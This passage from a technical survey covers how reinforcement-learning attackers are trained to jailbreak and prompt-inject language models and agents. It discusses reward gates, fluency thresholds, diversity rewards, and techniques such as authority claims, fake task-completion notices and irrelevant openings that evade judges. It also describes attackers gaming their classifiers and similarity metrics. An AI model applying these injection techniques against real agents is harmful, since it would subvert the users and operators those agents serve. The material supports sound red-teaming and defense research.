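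### Who can afford the queries

RL-Hammer trained on 310 goals for 40 passes, with 8 attacks per goal in each pass. This required about 99,000 queries to the robust target and as many to the easy one. The attacker is small enough to train on a single multi-GPU machine, so access to the target can be the larger obstacle. Wen and colleagues warn that a provider may detect so many adversarial queries and ban the account. They suggest using local models to select the most promising attacks before sending any to the real target.

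A trained attacker can still be cheaper than a search that starts afresh on every case. Yin, Geng and colleagues counted the queries needed for their 1,700 test cases:

| Method | Training queries | Test queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | 32,000 |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 17,000 | 47,000 |
| PAIR, which revises attacks in a dialogue | 0 | 74,460 | 74,460 |
| TAP, which searches a tree of revisions | 0 | 82,110 | 82,110 |
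| Search with a library of strategies | 0 | 194,140 | 194,140 |

Half of RL-Hammer's training queries go to the undefended model, so its training sends the defended target as many queries as PISmith's does. PAIR uses about 44 queries per case and PISmith uses 10 after training, so PISmith's total, including training, is lower after roughly 440 cases. For a handful of cases, PAIR's search needs fewer queries, but its average success rate was 16%, compared with PISmith's 87%.

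Each query costs more when the target is an agent. AutoInject allows up to 260 runs for each pair of user task and malicious goal. Chen and colleagues tested several models on all 949 pairs in AgentDojo, but tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 144 because of the cost.

The target's developer has a large advantage over outsiders because it can query the model without risking a ban and give the attacker the model's reasoning, which outsiders never see. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

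Outsiders can reduce their costs by reusing an attacker. An attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues had trained on successive models up to Terra broke 47.3% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts against a new target, GPT-6 Luna, without further training. Against Muse Spark 1.2, also a new target, its success rate started at 35.5% and rose to 82.3% with further training. A new model that gives an untrained attacker no reward may therefore still be a workable training target for an attacker that has already learned on earlier models.

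## Which requirements on the prompt still belong in the reward

An attack can make the target fail and still be useless to the builder. It may be a string of gibberish that any simple filter would block. It may break the *threat model*, the description of what a real attacker could control, for instance by rewriting the developer's instructions when an outsider could only post a product review. It may aim at an easier goal than the one assigned. Or it may already contain the harm it asks for. If an attack includes a complete scam email and asks for better punctuation, the reply will contain a scam email, and a classifier may well flag it even though the target only corrected the punctuation. A reward computed from the response alone can be high in all four cases.

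Keeping an attack within the threat model often requires no reward. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker wraps its injection in a pair of tags, and Yin, Jin and colleagues insert only the text between the tags into fixed places, such as a tool's output. The attacker can't change anything else, whatever it learns in training. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI's training environments for GPT-Red also specify what the attacker controls.

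Checking the target's response is usually the best way to catch an attack that has dropped its goal. *SEMA* (2026), which trains an attacker to plan a whole conversation in advance, scores the target's final reply partly on how well it matches the original request. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) instead uses a classifier to check whether the attack text matches the goal. This gives the attacker feedback before it has any successes, but it may also penalize an attack for disguising the goal cleverly. *Jailbreak-R1* uses this reward during a warm-up stage, and warns that strict constraints early in training make attacks less varied.

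The judge also has to compare the response with the attack and credit only the harmful content that the response adds, not what it repeats from the attack.

### Gates and bonuses

Other requirements apply to the attack text itself, such as a format or a length limit. A builder can impose one as a *gate*, so that an attack earns nothing unless it complies, or as a *bonus*, an extra payment for complying. Let $s$ be 1 if the attack succeeds, $v$ be 1 if it complies, and both be 0 otherwise. With a bonus of size $w$, the two rewards are

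$$R_{\text{gate}}=v\,s,\qquad R_{\text{bonus}}=s+w\,v .$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful attack, plus a bonus of 0.1 for correct format, and that 0.1% of attacks succeed and 30% have the correct format. Raising format compliance from 30% to 100% increases the average reward by $0.1\times0.7=0.07$, while doubling the success rate to 0.2% increases it by only 0.001. Format is also far easier to learn, so training mainly improves format compliance.

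With a gate, a prompt gets no reward for correct format alone. If format and success are independent, raising compliance from 30% to 100% adds only 0.0007 to the average reward, all of it from successes that would otherwise have gone unrewarded.

On the averages above, shrinking the bonus to about 0.0014 would make the two improvements equally valuable. But group-relative training divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which cancels the size of the bonus whenever nothing else varies. In a group of ten failed attacks, three of them in the correct format, the three get an advantage of +1.53 and the others −0.65, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.0001. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 99% of groups of ten contain no success, so the attacker can learn only format from them.

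In RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues required the attacker to put its final prompt inside special tags and gave a reward of 1 only if the attack succeeded and the format was right. When they tried a separate reward for format, the attacker quickly overfitted to it and ended with a low attack success rate, "even with a small weight on this reward". They give no figures for that trial. When they dropped the format requirement, the attacker wrote extremely long, repetitive prompts and sometimes random tokens.

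Work outside red-teaming supports the same conclusion. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and in at most 4,000 tokens. Length was the easier goal, and with ordinary group-relative training, cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition test by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. Under the same training method, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% on that test but didn't improve on the other four. The gains were larger and more consistent when they also normalized each reward separately. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculated how group-relative training behaves when a main reward conflicts with a secondary one, and found that no single low weight on the secondary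 reward was safe in every case.

Bonuses can still work when success is common. The NVIDIA system described earlier gives a well-formatted attack that fails slightly more than the minimum reward, but its attacker succeeded about a third of the time before any training, so rewards for real successes could compete with the format bonus. Wen and colleagues added a reward for evading a language-model judge, in a setting where the attacker already succeeded every time. The judge's detection rate fell from 85% to zero, while the attack success rate fell only to 97%.

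A bonus can help even when successes are rare, if the behavior it rewards also makes success more likely. In *David vs. Goliath*, removing the reward for a coherent strategy lowered the success rate on one set of held-out tasks from 67.0% to 58.5%. A bonus for including a pair of tags doesn't meet this condition, because the tags don't make success more likely.

### What a gate costs

A gate makes a sparse reward sparser. In the example, the share of attacks that receive any reward falls from 0.1% to 0.03%, and the chance that a group of 12 contains a rewarded attack falls from 1.2% to about 0.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends giving secondary rewards only when the main outcome is good, but warns that this can't shape behavior if the outcome is near zero on almost every attempt. In that case, it suggests fine-tuning on examples first, giving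 partial credit or using a curriculum. Fine-tuning is the obvious choice for a format requirement, because examples of correct format are easy to produce without any successful attacks.

When requirements can be met to different degrees, a builder can multiply their scores. *CHASE* (2026) multiplies a score for getting past the target's refusals by a score for keeping the original intent, and sets the reward to zero for a clean refusal. For example, one attack might score 0.9 for getting past refusals and 0.1 for intent, while another scores 0.5 on both. Their averages are equal, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so multiplication favors the second attack, which better preserves the original intent.

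Multiplying is the same as gating when scores are pass-fail, and it works as a softer gate when they are graded. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which concerns the length of models' answers, reports that hard cutoffs did worse than multiplication. *David vs. Goliath* also applies penalties by multiplication. It halves the reward if the target refuses at any point and multiplies it by 0.4 if the target ends the conversation. An attack that succeeds after an initial refusal therefore keeps half its reward, whereas a gate would have reduced it to zero.

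### Does an attack have to sound natural?

Researchers disagree about whether the reward should favor natural language. Lee and colleagues argue that it should, because simple filters can block unnatural prompts. They train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which has the form

$$R(x)=h(x)^{a}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{b}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the geometric mean of the toxicity scores of several responses, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that a reference language model assigns to the prompt, and $a$ and $b$ set their weights.

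Their own examples show the problem with the second term. Three grammatical prompts all have toxicity scores of at least 0.94. One is a short request for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy, with a log-likelihood score of −26. The other two, about credit-card phishing and extracting chemicals, are longer and more specific, and they score −83 and −88. A gap of 57 is a factor of more than $10^{24}$ in likelihood. The short request therefore gets a far higher total reward, although all three do about equally well against the target, because every extra word lowers a text's likelihood and rare words lower it more.

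According to Lee and colleagues, putting too much weight on toxicity leads to odd text that exploits the classifier, while putting too much on likelihood leads to natural prompts that don't work. To avoid this tradeoff, they add a second stage of training. They collect the prompts from the first stage that exceeded a threshold on each score, then fine-tune the original model to imitate them all equally, so likelihood above the threshold gives a prompt no advantage. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, the share of prompts that drew a toxic response rose from 12% to 85%. This gain can't be attributed to the thresholds alone, because imitation also changes how the attacker learns.

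RL-Hammer's results suggest that none of this is necessary. Wen and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, which also keeps an attacker close to a reference model. The attacker then earned almost perfect rewards, whereas even a penalty weight of 0.01 led to a noticeably worse solution. The attacks stayed readable without any explicit reward for fluency, and a filter that looks for improbable text caught none of them, compared with 85% of GCG's. They can still sound unnatural, though. One printed attack, trained on Claude Sonnet 4, repeats the same instruction many times in slightly different words.

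Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, provide the most useful evidence on the dispute, because they kept the attacker and target fixed and varied the fluency term. They counted distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts, using two versions of the training method:

| Fluency term | Original method | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
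| Threshold on the whole prompt's log-likelihood | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

With no fluency term, the attacker drifted into gibberish, because the toxicity classifier gave nonsense a score of around 0.2 to 0.3. Multiplying the reward by the prompt's likelihood prevented this but confined the attacker to text that the reference model would probably write. A threshold on the total log-likelihood still penalizes length. If each token lowers the total by 4 on average, a cutoff of −150 rules out prompts longer than 37 tokens. Kwon and colleagues therefore average only the few least likely tokens, seven in their experiments, and give zero reward if that average is too low. A rare name then lowers the average only a little, but a run of random characters pushes it below the cutoff. The cutoff still needs tuning. About −10 worked well, but at −20 or lower the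 attacker failed as it had without a fluency term.

The two camps can both be right, because their systems differ in ways that affect how much an attacker gains from gibberish. RL-Hammer's grader checks whether the agent took a particular action with the right details, so nonsense that does nothing gets zero reward. Lee and Kwon use classifiers that can give nonsense partial credit. Training an attacker to maximize reward favors a sensible attack that scores 0.9 over gibberish that scores 0.25. An attacker trained to write prompts in proportion to their reward has to spread its probability over every string that gets any reward, and there are vastly more nonsense strings than sensible ones. RL-Hammer also starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that already writes well, compared with 1.5 billion for Kwon's attacker, and Wen and colleagues partly credit their format gate for preventing a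 collapse into nonsense. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

If a builder cares about naturalness only because a deployed filter would block strange text, it is more direct to run that filter as part of the target. Blocked attacks then fail, so the reward does not need a separate term for naturalness.

### Success as a threshold

Thresholds can also apply to success itself. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that the difference between unsafe scores of 0.83 and 0.96 is hardly meaningful, since the score often just reflects a classifier's confidence. An attacker that chases the last few points gives up variety and learns the classifier's quirks. Their method therefore maximizes a reward $D$, made up mostly of terms for variety, while keeping the average unsafe score $u$ and the average fluency score $f$ above set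 levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda,\mu\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[D]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[u]-\tau_u\big)+\mu\big(\mathbb{E}[f]-\tau_f\big).$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ change automatically during training. With $\tau_u=0.7$, an average unsafe score of 0.6 raises $\lambda$, which pushes the attacker towards success. If the average reaches 0.8, $\lambda$ falls, which gives variety more relative weight.

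This is looser than a gate because it constrains the average and not each attack. An attacker can satisfy a threshold of 0.7 with 70% clear successes and 30% failures, and the measured success rates did follow the thresholds closely. Zhao and colleagues compared the method with curiosity-driven red-teaming, which adds up success, fluency and novelty with fixed weights. They tuned those weights so that the success rates roughly matched:

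| Threshold | Success rate: DiveR-CT / fixed weights | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87% / 87% | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 69% / 69% | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 49% / 44% | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.40 / 0.36 |

Higher values mean more variety in both of the last columns. DiveR-CT does better throughout, but it also uses a better novelty reward, which compares each new prompt with the most similar earlier prompts instead of all earlier ones. When Zhao and colleagues gave the fixed-weight method the same novelty reward, it reached 0.83 and 0.39 at a success rate of 48%, close to DiveR-CT's 0.84 and 0.40. The novelty reward therefore accounts for most of the gain in variety of meaning at that level, but not for most of the much smaller gain in variety of wording. Setting a threshold for fluency instead of maximizing it also helped only slightly,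 and the differences were within the variation between runs.

Two other results support thresholds more strongly. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier that wasn't used in training. At similar success rates on the first classifier, DiveR-CT's attacks did better on the second, which suggests that they exploited fewer of the first classifier's errors. Fixed weights also failed to carry over to new targets. The main experiments attacked a small, weak model based on GPT-2. Against two safety-trained Llama models, the fixed-weight method's success rate dropped sharply, while DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate and more variety. But a threshold doesn't help if the attacker can't reach it, because $\lambda$ then climbs to its cap and stays there, and the method becomes a weighted sum with a very large weight on success.

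### Sorting the requirements

A requirement belongs in a gate if an attack that breaks it would be worthless even when the target fails, and if a check can reliably detect the violation. An unreliable gate discards real successes, which are scarce. If breaking the requirement only makes an attack less valuable, or if the check gives a graded score, a multiplicative penalty or a loose threshold is safer. A requirement that only describes what attacks usually look like should stay out of the reward.

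| Requirement | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Changes only what a real attacker could change | Build it into the environment, or else use a gate |
| Has a readable format and a limited length | Gate, after fine-tuning on the format if compliance is low |
| Contains prescribed data, such as a given phone number | Gate |
| Gets a response that serves the assigned goal | Part of the success check, or a multiplied score |
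| Gets harmful content that the attack did not supply | Part of the success check |
| Is fluent | Loose threshold if the grader gives credit to gibberish, otherwise leave out |
| Gets past a deployed filter | Run the filter as part of the target |
| Sounds dangerous or resembles known jailbreaks | Leave out |

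## Getting varied attacks and measuring coverage

Even with a valid reward and sensible gates, an attacker can end up repeating one successful attack with small variations. This is called *mode collapse*. Most targets can fail in many distinct ways, and the *coverage* of a set of attacks is how many of those ways it reveals. A collapsed attacker can have almost no coverage even when nearly 100% of its attacks succeed.

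### Why a correct reward produces narrow attacks

Expected reward is the average reward over attacks, weighted by how often the attacker writes each one, so it is highest when the attacker writes only the best attack. Suppose fifty attacks each succeed 80% of the time and one other succeeds 81% of the time. An attacker that used them all equally often would succeed about 80% of the time. Writing only the best attack would raise that to 81%, but the attacker would no longer expose the other fifty weaknesses.

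When two attacks work equally well, training favours the one the attacker already writes more often. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, the attacker writes attack A six times and attack B once, and all seven succeed while the eighth attempt fails. Every success gets the same advantage, but A gets it six times, so A's probability grows faster than B's and A takes up more of the next group. Once all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero, so nothing pushes the attacker back towards B.

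*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RL-Hammer to produce training data, but the attacks it generated against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model concentrated on two templates.

Later work mostly extends or is compared with three methods from 2024: a bonus for novelty, sequences of attacks that have to differ in style, and sampling attacks in proportion to their reward.

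### A bonus for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, pay the attacker for prompts that differ from the ones it has already written. Their attacker maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\lambda_E\log p_\theta(x)+\lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the toxicity of the target's response and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of a term. The $\lambda_E$ term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. The two $B$ terms compare the prompt with the set $X$ of all prompts written so far in training:

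$$B_{\text{words}}(x)=-\sum_{n}\text{SelfBLEU}_X(x,n),\qquad B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in X}\cos\big(e(x),e(x')\big).$$

SelfBLEU measures how many sequences of $n$ words the prompt shares with earlier prompts. The function $e$ is an *embedding* model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

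Novelty, unlike entropy, depends on past attacks. An attacker that picks at random among twenty known attacks keeps a high entropy forever without having to find a new one. Under a novelty bonus, each repetition adds another copy to $X$ and reduces the bonus for the next repetition.

Hong and colleagues tested this with a very small attacker, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. The bonus increased variety against a plain GPT-2 that continued film reviews, but left the rate of toxic responses about the same. It increased both variety and the rate of toxic responses against two models trained to follow instructions, including the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, presumably because toxic responses from these models were harder to find, so exploring helped.

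They also tried simpler remedies. A stronger KL penalty made the attacks more varied but drew fewer toxic responses, and no penalty strength matched the novelty bonus on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes the attacker's word choice more random, produced less variety than the bonus did at 0.7. An entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording.

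The best-known result from Hong and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, which had produced no toxic responses on a standard test, their attacker found 196 prompts that a classifier counted as successes. The four examples printed beside this result are odd rather than toxic. In one, the target tells the user that becoming a doctor is unrealistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gives this a 94% probability of being toxic. A novelty bonus makes the attacker try many unusual prompts, which also gives it more chances to find the classifier's mistakes.

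Lee and colleagues later trained the same type of attacker against the same Llama model with Llama-Guard as the grader. None of the attacker's 10,000 prompts scored above 0.2 for toxicity.

### Attacks written in sequence

Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with different goals often shared a pattern. For example, two attacks about different kinds of harm both asked for a satirical newspaper column with a jokey title. A novelty measure based on meaning rates such a pair as varied, even though a target that learned to handle the satire trick would resist both.

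Their attacker therefore writes several attacks in a row on the same goal, five in training and ten in testing. Before each new attempt, it receives its earlier attacks and whether they worked, with a request for something different. From the second attempt on, the reward includes a term for how far the new attack is from the most similar earlier one:

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(e_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,e_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big).$$

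The style embedding $e_{\text{style}}$ is an attack's ordinary embedding without the part that describes the goal. To find that part, Beutel and colleagues embed all the goals in a training batch and compute the subspace these embeddings span. They then subtract the attack's projection onto that subspace from its ordinary embedding.

The subtraction matters because attacks on the same goal have a lot in common. Suppose two attacks each have a component of 0.95 in the direction of their shared goal and 0.31 in their own style direction, and the two style directions are orthogonal. Their cosine is $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, so without the subtraction, switching to an entirely new style would earn a diversity reward of only 0.10. With the subtraction, the cosine is 0 and the reward is 1.

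The attacker could also look more varied by padding its attacks with arbitrary text, so the reward includes a length penalty. Another term keeps the first attack of each sequence close to an example written for its goal. Beutel and colleagues multiply all the terms. In the jailbreak experiments, averaged over three training runs, the results were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more variety:

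| Attacker | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty bonus from Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| One attack per goal | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Sequence, rewarded for overall variety | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Sequence, rewarded for variety of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

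The sequences were more varied than anything else that worked, though each of the two did best on the measure used to reward it. The novelty bonus quadrupled both variety scores compared with rewarding success alone, but its attacks still looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". Its success rate also had a spread of 42 percentage points between runs.

For prompt injections, the sequences helped less. Overall variety was 0.20 or 0.21 for every trained attacker and 0.23 for the untrained one, so most of the variety seems to have come from the generated goals. Variety of style was 0.56 with one attack per goal and 0.62 with style-rewarded sequences, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The one clear effect of training on sequences was that attacks became more varied over the ten attempts, whereas an attacker trained to write single attacks didn't become more varied when asked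 for something new.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues change the objective instead of adding a bonus. Their attacker, which writes prompts with probabilities proportional to their rewards, is a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet. With $R(x)$ as the reward described earlier, for toxic responses and natural wording, training minimizes the *trajectory-balance loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,p_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2 .$$

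The attacker learns the number $Z$ together with its other parameters. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $p_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z$, so each prompt's probability is proportional to its reward, as required, and $Z$ equals the sum of all the rewards.

Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so that $Z$ should be 1.8. The attacker has nearly collapsed onto the first:

| Attack | Reward | Current probability | Loss | Ideal probability |
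|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 90% | 0.35 | 50% |
| B | 0.8 | 5% | 4.77 | 44% |
| C | 0.1 | 5% | 0.01 | 6% |

Reducing the loss makes A less likely, even though it is the best attack, and makes B much more likely. An attacker that maximized expected reward would instead make A more likely and stop producing B.

In theory, the two approaches are closer than this suggests. The ideal attacker under a KL penalty also writes each prompt with probability proportional to some quantity, and a GFlowNet with that quantity as its reward would have the same ideal. In practice, they differ in how they learn. The trajectory-balance loss applies to any prompt, including one the attacker wrote long ago, so Lee and colleagues can keep training on stored attacks and on samples drawn at unusual temperatures. Yun and colleagues point out that the algorithm used with the novelty bonus learns from the current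 attacker's samples and can't easily reuse old ones, so the attacker forgets attacks it has stopped writing.

The most convincing evidence for the GFlowNet is that its prompts also work on other models, a result that doesn't depend on any measure of variety. Lee and colleagues trained several attackers against Gemma-2b-it and tried 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models. Prompts from ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it, 91% on one other model and 0% on the remaining nine, because the attacker had learned to write almost the same prompt every time. Prompts from the GFlowNet, with its second stage of imitation training, succeeded 85% of the time on Gemma-2b-it and between 23% and 77% on the others. A set of prompts that works on all ten models must contain either several tricks or one that works very generally.

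Toxicity and variety are hard to balance. When Lee and colleagues varied the weight on toxicity, the GFlowNet alone produced prompts that were either toxic but repetitive or varied but harmless. Adding the second stage made the results much less sensitive to the weight.

GFlowNets can still collapse onto attacks that all mean the same thing. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues, the attacker that kept asking where somebody lives was a GFlowNet. Its attacks looked varied because it phrased the question in many ways. Sampling in proportion to reward adds variety only among attacks the attacker has already found, and once it has an easy source of reward, training does little to push it to search for a harder one. Yun and colleagues respond by patching the target during training so that old attacks stop earning rewards.

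### Gaming the variety reward

Wen and colleagues tested most directly whether rewards for variety produce varied attacks. To make RL-Hammer's attacks less uniform, they added a reward for low similarity between attacks and trained a separate attacker with each of several similarity measures. BLEU counts shared word sequences. BERTScore matches words by their meaning in context. The third measure is the cosine between embeddings, and the fourth is the verdict of a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Lower scores mean more varied attacks:

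| Reward for variety | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Model's verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Model's verdict | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |
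| *Malicious instructions alone, without an attacker* | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |

Every reward improved its own measure, and the success rate never fell below 97%. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found that they still used the same strategy. The attacker rewarded for a low BLEU score changed capital letters and swapped words. The attacker rewarded for distant embeddings began with an unrelated question, such as one about the sleeping habits of ancient civilizations, and then repeated its usual attack.

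The table contains hints of this. Training on BLEU raised the embedding similarity between attacks from 0.65 to 0.72. Training on BLEU and embeddings together lowered it to 0.18, below the 0.27 for the bare malicious instructions. Attacks that are less alike than the tasks they carry probably contain a lot of unrelated material. The language model was no harder to mislead, since it gave the attacks with irrelevant openings a near-perfect score of 0.01.

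The test has limits. Wen and colleagues give a few examples but don't report how many attacks shared a strategy. The target was also probably an easy one, because the 31% success rate of the bare instructions matches the rate for the undefended Llama model. An attacker can add decorations against an easy target without losing successes, but they might lower the success rate more against a robust one.

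In one study, attackers trained from different random starting points settled on different strategies, one polite and deferential, another commanding. Using several attackers can therefore cover more strategies than using one, even if each has collapsed to a single strategy, but each attacker needs its own training run. Training against several targets also adds variety.

### What the measures reward

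Any measure can fail in the same way, whether it is used as a reward or as a final score. Embedding distance can mislead badly, as a small example shows. Suppose an attack's embedding combines three unrelated parts (the goal, the technique and any irrelevant opening) whose squared sizes add up to 1.

The first set contains ten rewordings of one technique for one goal, each with a different irrelevant opening. The opening accounts for 0.6 of each embedding, the goal for 0.3 and the technique for 0.1. Any two attacks share the goal and the technique, so their cosine similarity is 0.4 and their distance is 0.6. The second set contains three different techniques for the same goal, with no openings. The goal accounts for 0.7 of each embedding and the technique for 0.3. Any two attacks share only the goal, so their cosine similarity is 0.7 and their distance is 0.3.

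| | Ten rewordings | Three techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Vendi score | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Harm categories | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct techniques | 1 | 3 |

The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a set contains from the similarities between them all. Both embedding measures give the ten rewordings a much higher score than the second set. Yet a target that learned to resist one technique would stop all ten, while two attacks in the second set would still work.

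Replacing the goal with a placeholder before computing the embeddings helps. In the example, the distance rises to 1 for the three techniques and to 0.86 for the ten rewordings, so the techniques correctly rank as more varied. But the rewordings still score close to the maximum because of their irrelevant openings.

Yun and colleagues measure variety by harm category. A safety classifier assigns each attack to a category, such as privacy, hate or violent crime, and the measure is the distance between categories. This made the GFlowNet's collapse visible, because a reworded request for a home address stays in the privacy category. But the measure doesn't capture variety within a category, so the two sets in the example get the same score. It also suits jailbreaks better than prompt injections, where the goals usually come from the test set rather than the attacker.

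| Measure | What can raise it without a new technique | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Changed capitals, synonyms | New techniques in familiar wording |
| Embedding distance | Irrelevant openings, new topics | New techniques on the same topic |
| Distance between harm categories | The same technique with another harmful request | New techniques within a category |
| Number of techniques that work | Labeling errors, techniques that are present but play no part | Techniques missing from the list |

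Any measure of variety should count only successful attacks. On Llama 2, the novelty-bonus attacker that Lee and colleagues tested had an average embedding distance of 0.85 and no successes. Their GFlowNet with the second stage had an average distance of 0.68 and succeeded 63% of the time. An attacker that wrote random sentences would have a higher average distance than either.

### A reward for unexplained strategies

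RETA, a system from He and colleagues, is designed to reward new strategies directly. It trains an attacker to write prompt injections that are then used to retrain a target. A language model first reads each injection and briefly describes its strategy, meaning how it makes the malicious task look like something the agent should do. For example, an injection might pretend that the user's task is finished and new instructions apply, or disguise the malicious task as an item on a to-do list.

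Many of these descriptions overlap, so RETA condenses them into a *dictionary* of basic strategies. With the embeddings of the descriptions as the columns of a matrix $X$, it looks for a set of basic vectors $V$ and weights $A$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\|X-VA\|^2+\alpha\,\|A\|_1 .$$

The first term is small when combinations of the basic vectors reproduce the descriptions accurately. The second penalizes every weight in use, so each description is represented by only a few basic strategies. A language model then puts each basic vector into words, using the descriptions most closely related to it.

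When the attacker writes a new injection, RETA finds the basic strategies that best reproduce its description. A judge model decides how fully they explain the injection, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward for variety is

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{\text{score}-1}{4}.$$

An injection that the dictionary explains completely gets a score of 5 and a reward of 0, while one with a score of 2 gets a reward of 0.75. Every 50 training steps, RETA adds the successful injections that scored 1 or 2 to its records and learns a new dictionary, so a strategy that was new in one period stops earning a reward in the next.

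Changing capitals or adding an irrelevant opening should earn little reward under this scheme, as long as the model that describes the strategies ignores such changes. GPT-4o-mini did not ignore them in RL-Hammer's test, although its task there was to compare whole attacks. RETA also records only successful injections in its dictionary, so a strange strategy that always fails keeps its reward for variety indefinitely. He and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting success more heavily than variety, and they train against an undefended target, where successes are common.

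To test the reward, they ran RL-Hammer with and without it for five periods of 50 steps. A fixed dictionary of earlier attacks served as the yardstick. After each period, they trained a fresh copy of the target on that period's attacks and measured how often a type of attack it had not trained on succeeded:

| | Explained by earlier strategies, first to last period | Success of the unfamiliar attack, first to last period |
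|---|---|---|
| Without the reward | 0.80 to 0.86 | 20% to 25% |
| With the reward | 0.78 to 0.66 | 50% to 20% |

The attacks moved away from the earlier strategies only when the attacker had the reward. But the measurement uses the same scoring method as the reward, so this could be another case of a reward improving its own measure. The second column avoids that problem but is hard to interpret, because the run with the reward started much worse and ended at only 20%, where the other run began. The comparison is consistent with the reward broadening the attacks, but it doesn't establish how much the reward helps.

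### Counting the techniques that work

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) works through PIAtlas, a published list of prompt-injection techniques, and requires no training. PIAtlas sorts injections by how their text is constructed. It has six classes, including obfuscation and social engineering, which are divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a standard injection. It then has a language model write one injection for every sub-technique. Finally, it rewrites each failed injection up to three times, keeping the sub-technique and using a judge's diagnosis of the failure. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts.

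Damianakis and Psounis report *technique coverage* alongside the success rate. If $T_i$ is the set of techniques present in successful injection $i$, the coverage is

$$\frac{\big|\bigcup_i T_i\big|}{34},$$

the share of listed techniques that appear in at least one success. A thousand successes with one technique count once. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, with success rates at roughly equal computing cost or less. For the two trained attackers, the counts of techniques come from longer runs.

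| Attacker | Scenarios with a success | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum-trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, only rewriting the standard injection | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full version | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, one try per sub-technique | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
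| Standard injection | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |

The attacker with the highest success rate broke nearly twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but covered ten fewer techniques, and more than 99% of its successful attacks contained a claim of authority. The same trade-off between success rate and variety appears between the two versions of AutoPI, which share an engine. Damianakis and Psounis limited both to 529 attempts. The version that rewrites the standard injection broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, all of which had appeared by the hundredth attempt. The full version had reached 24 techniques by its hundredth attempt and 31 by the end.

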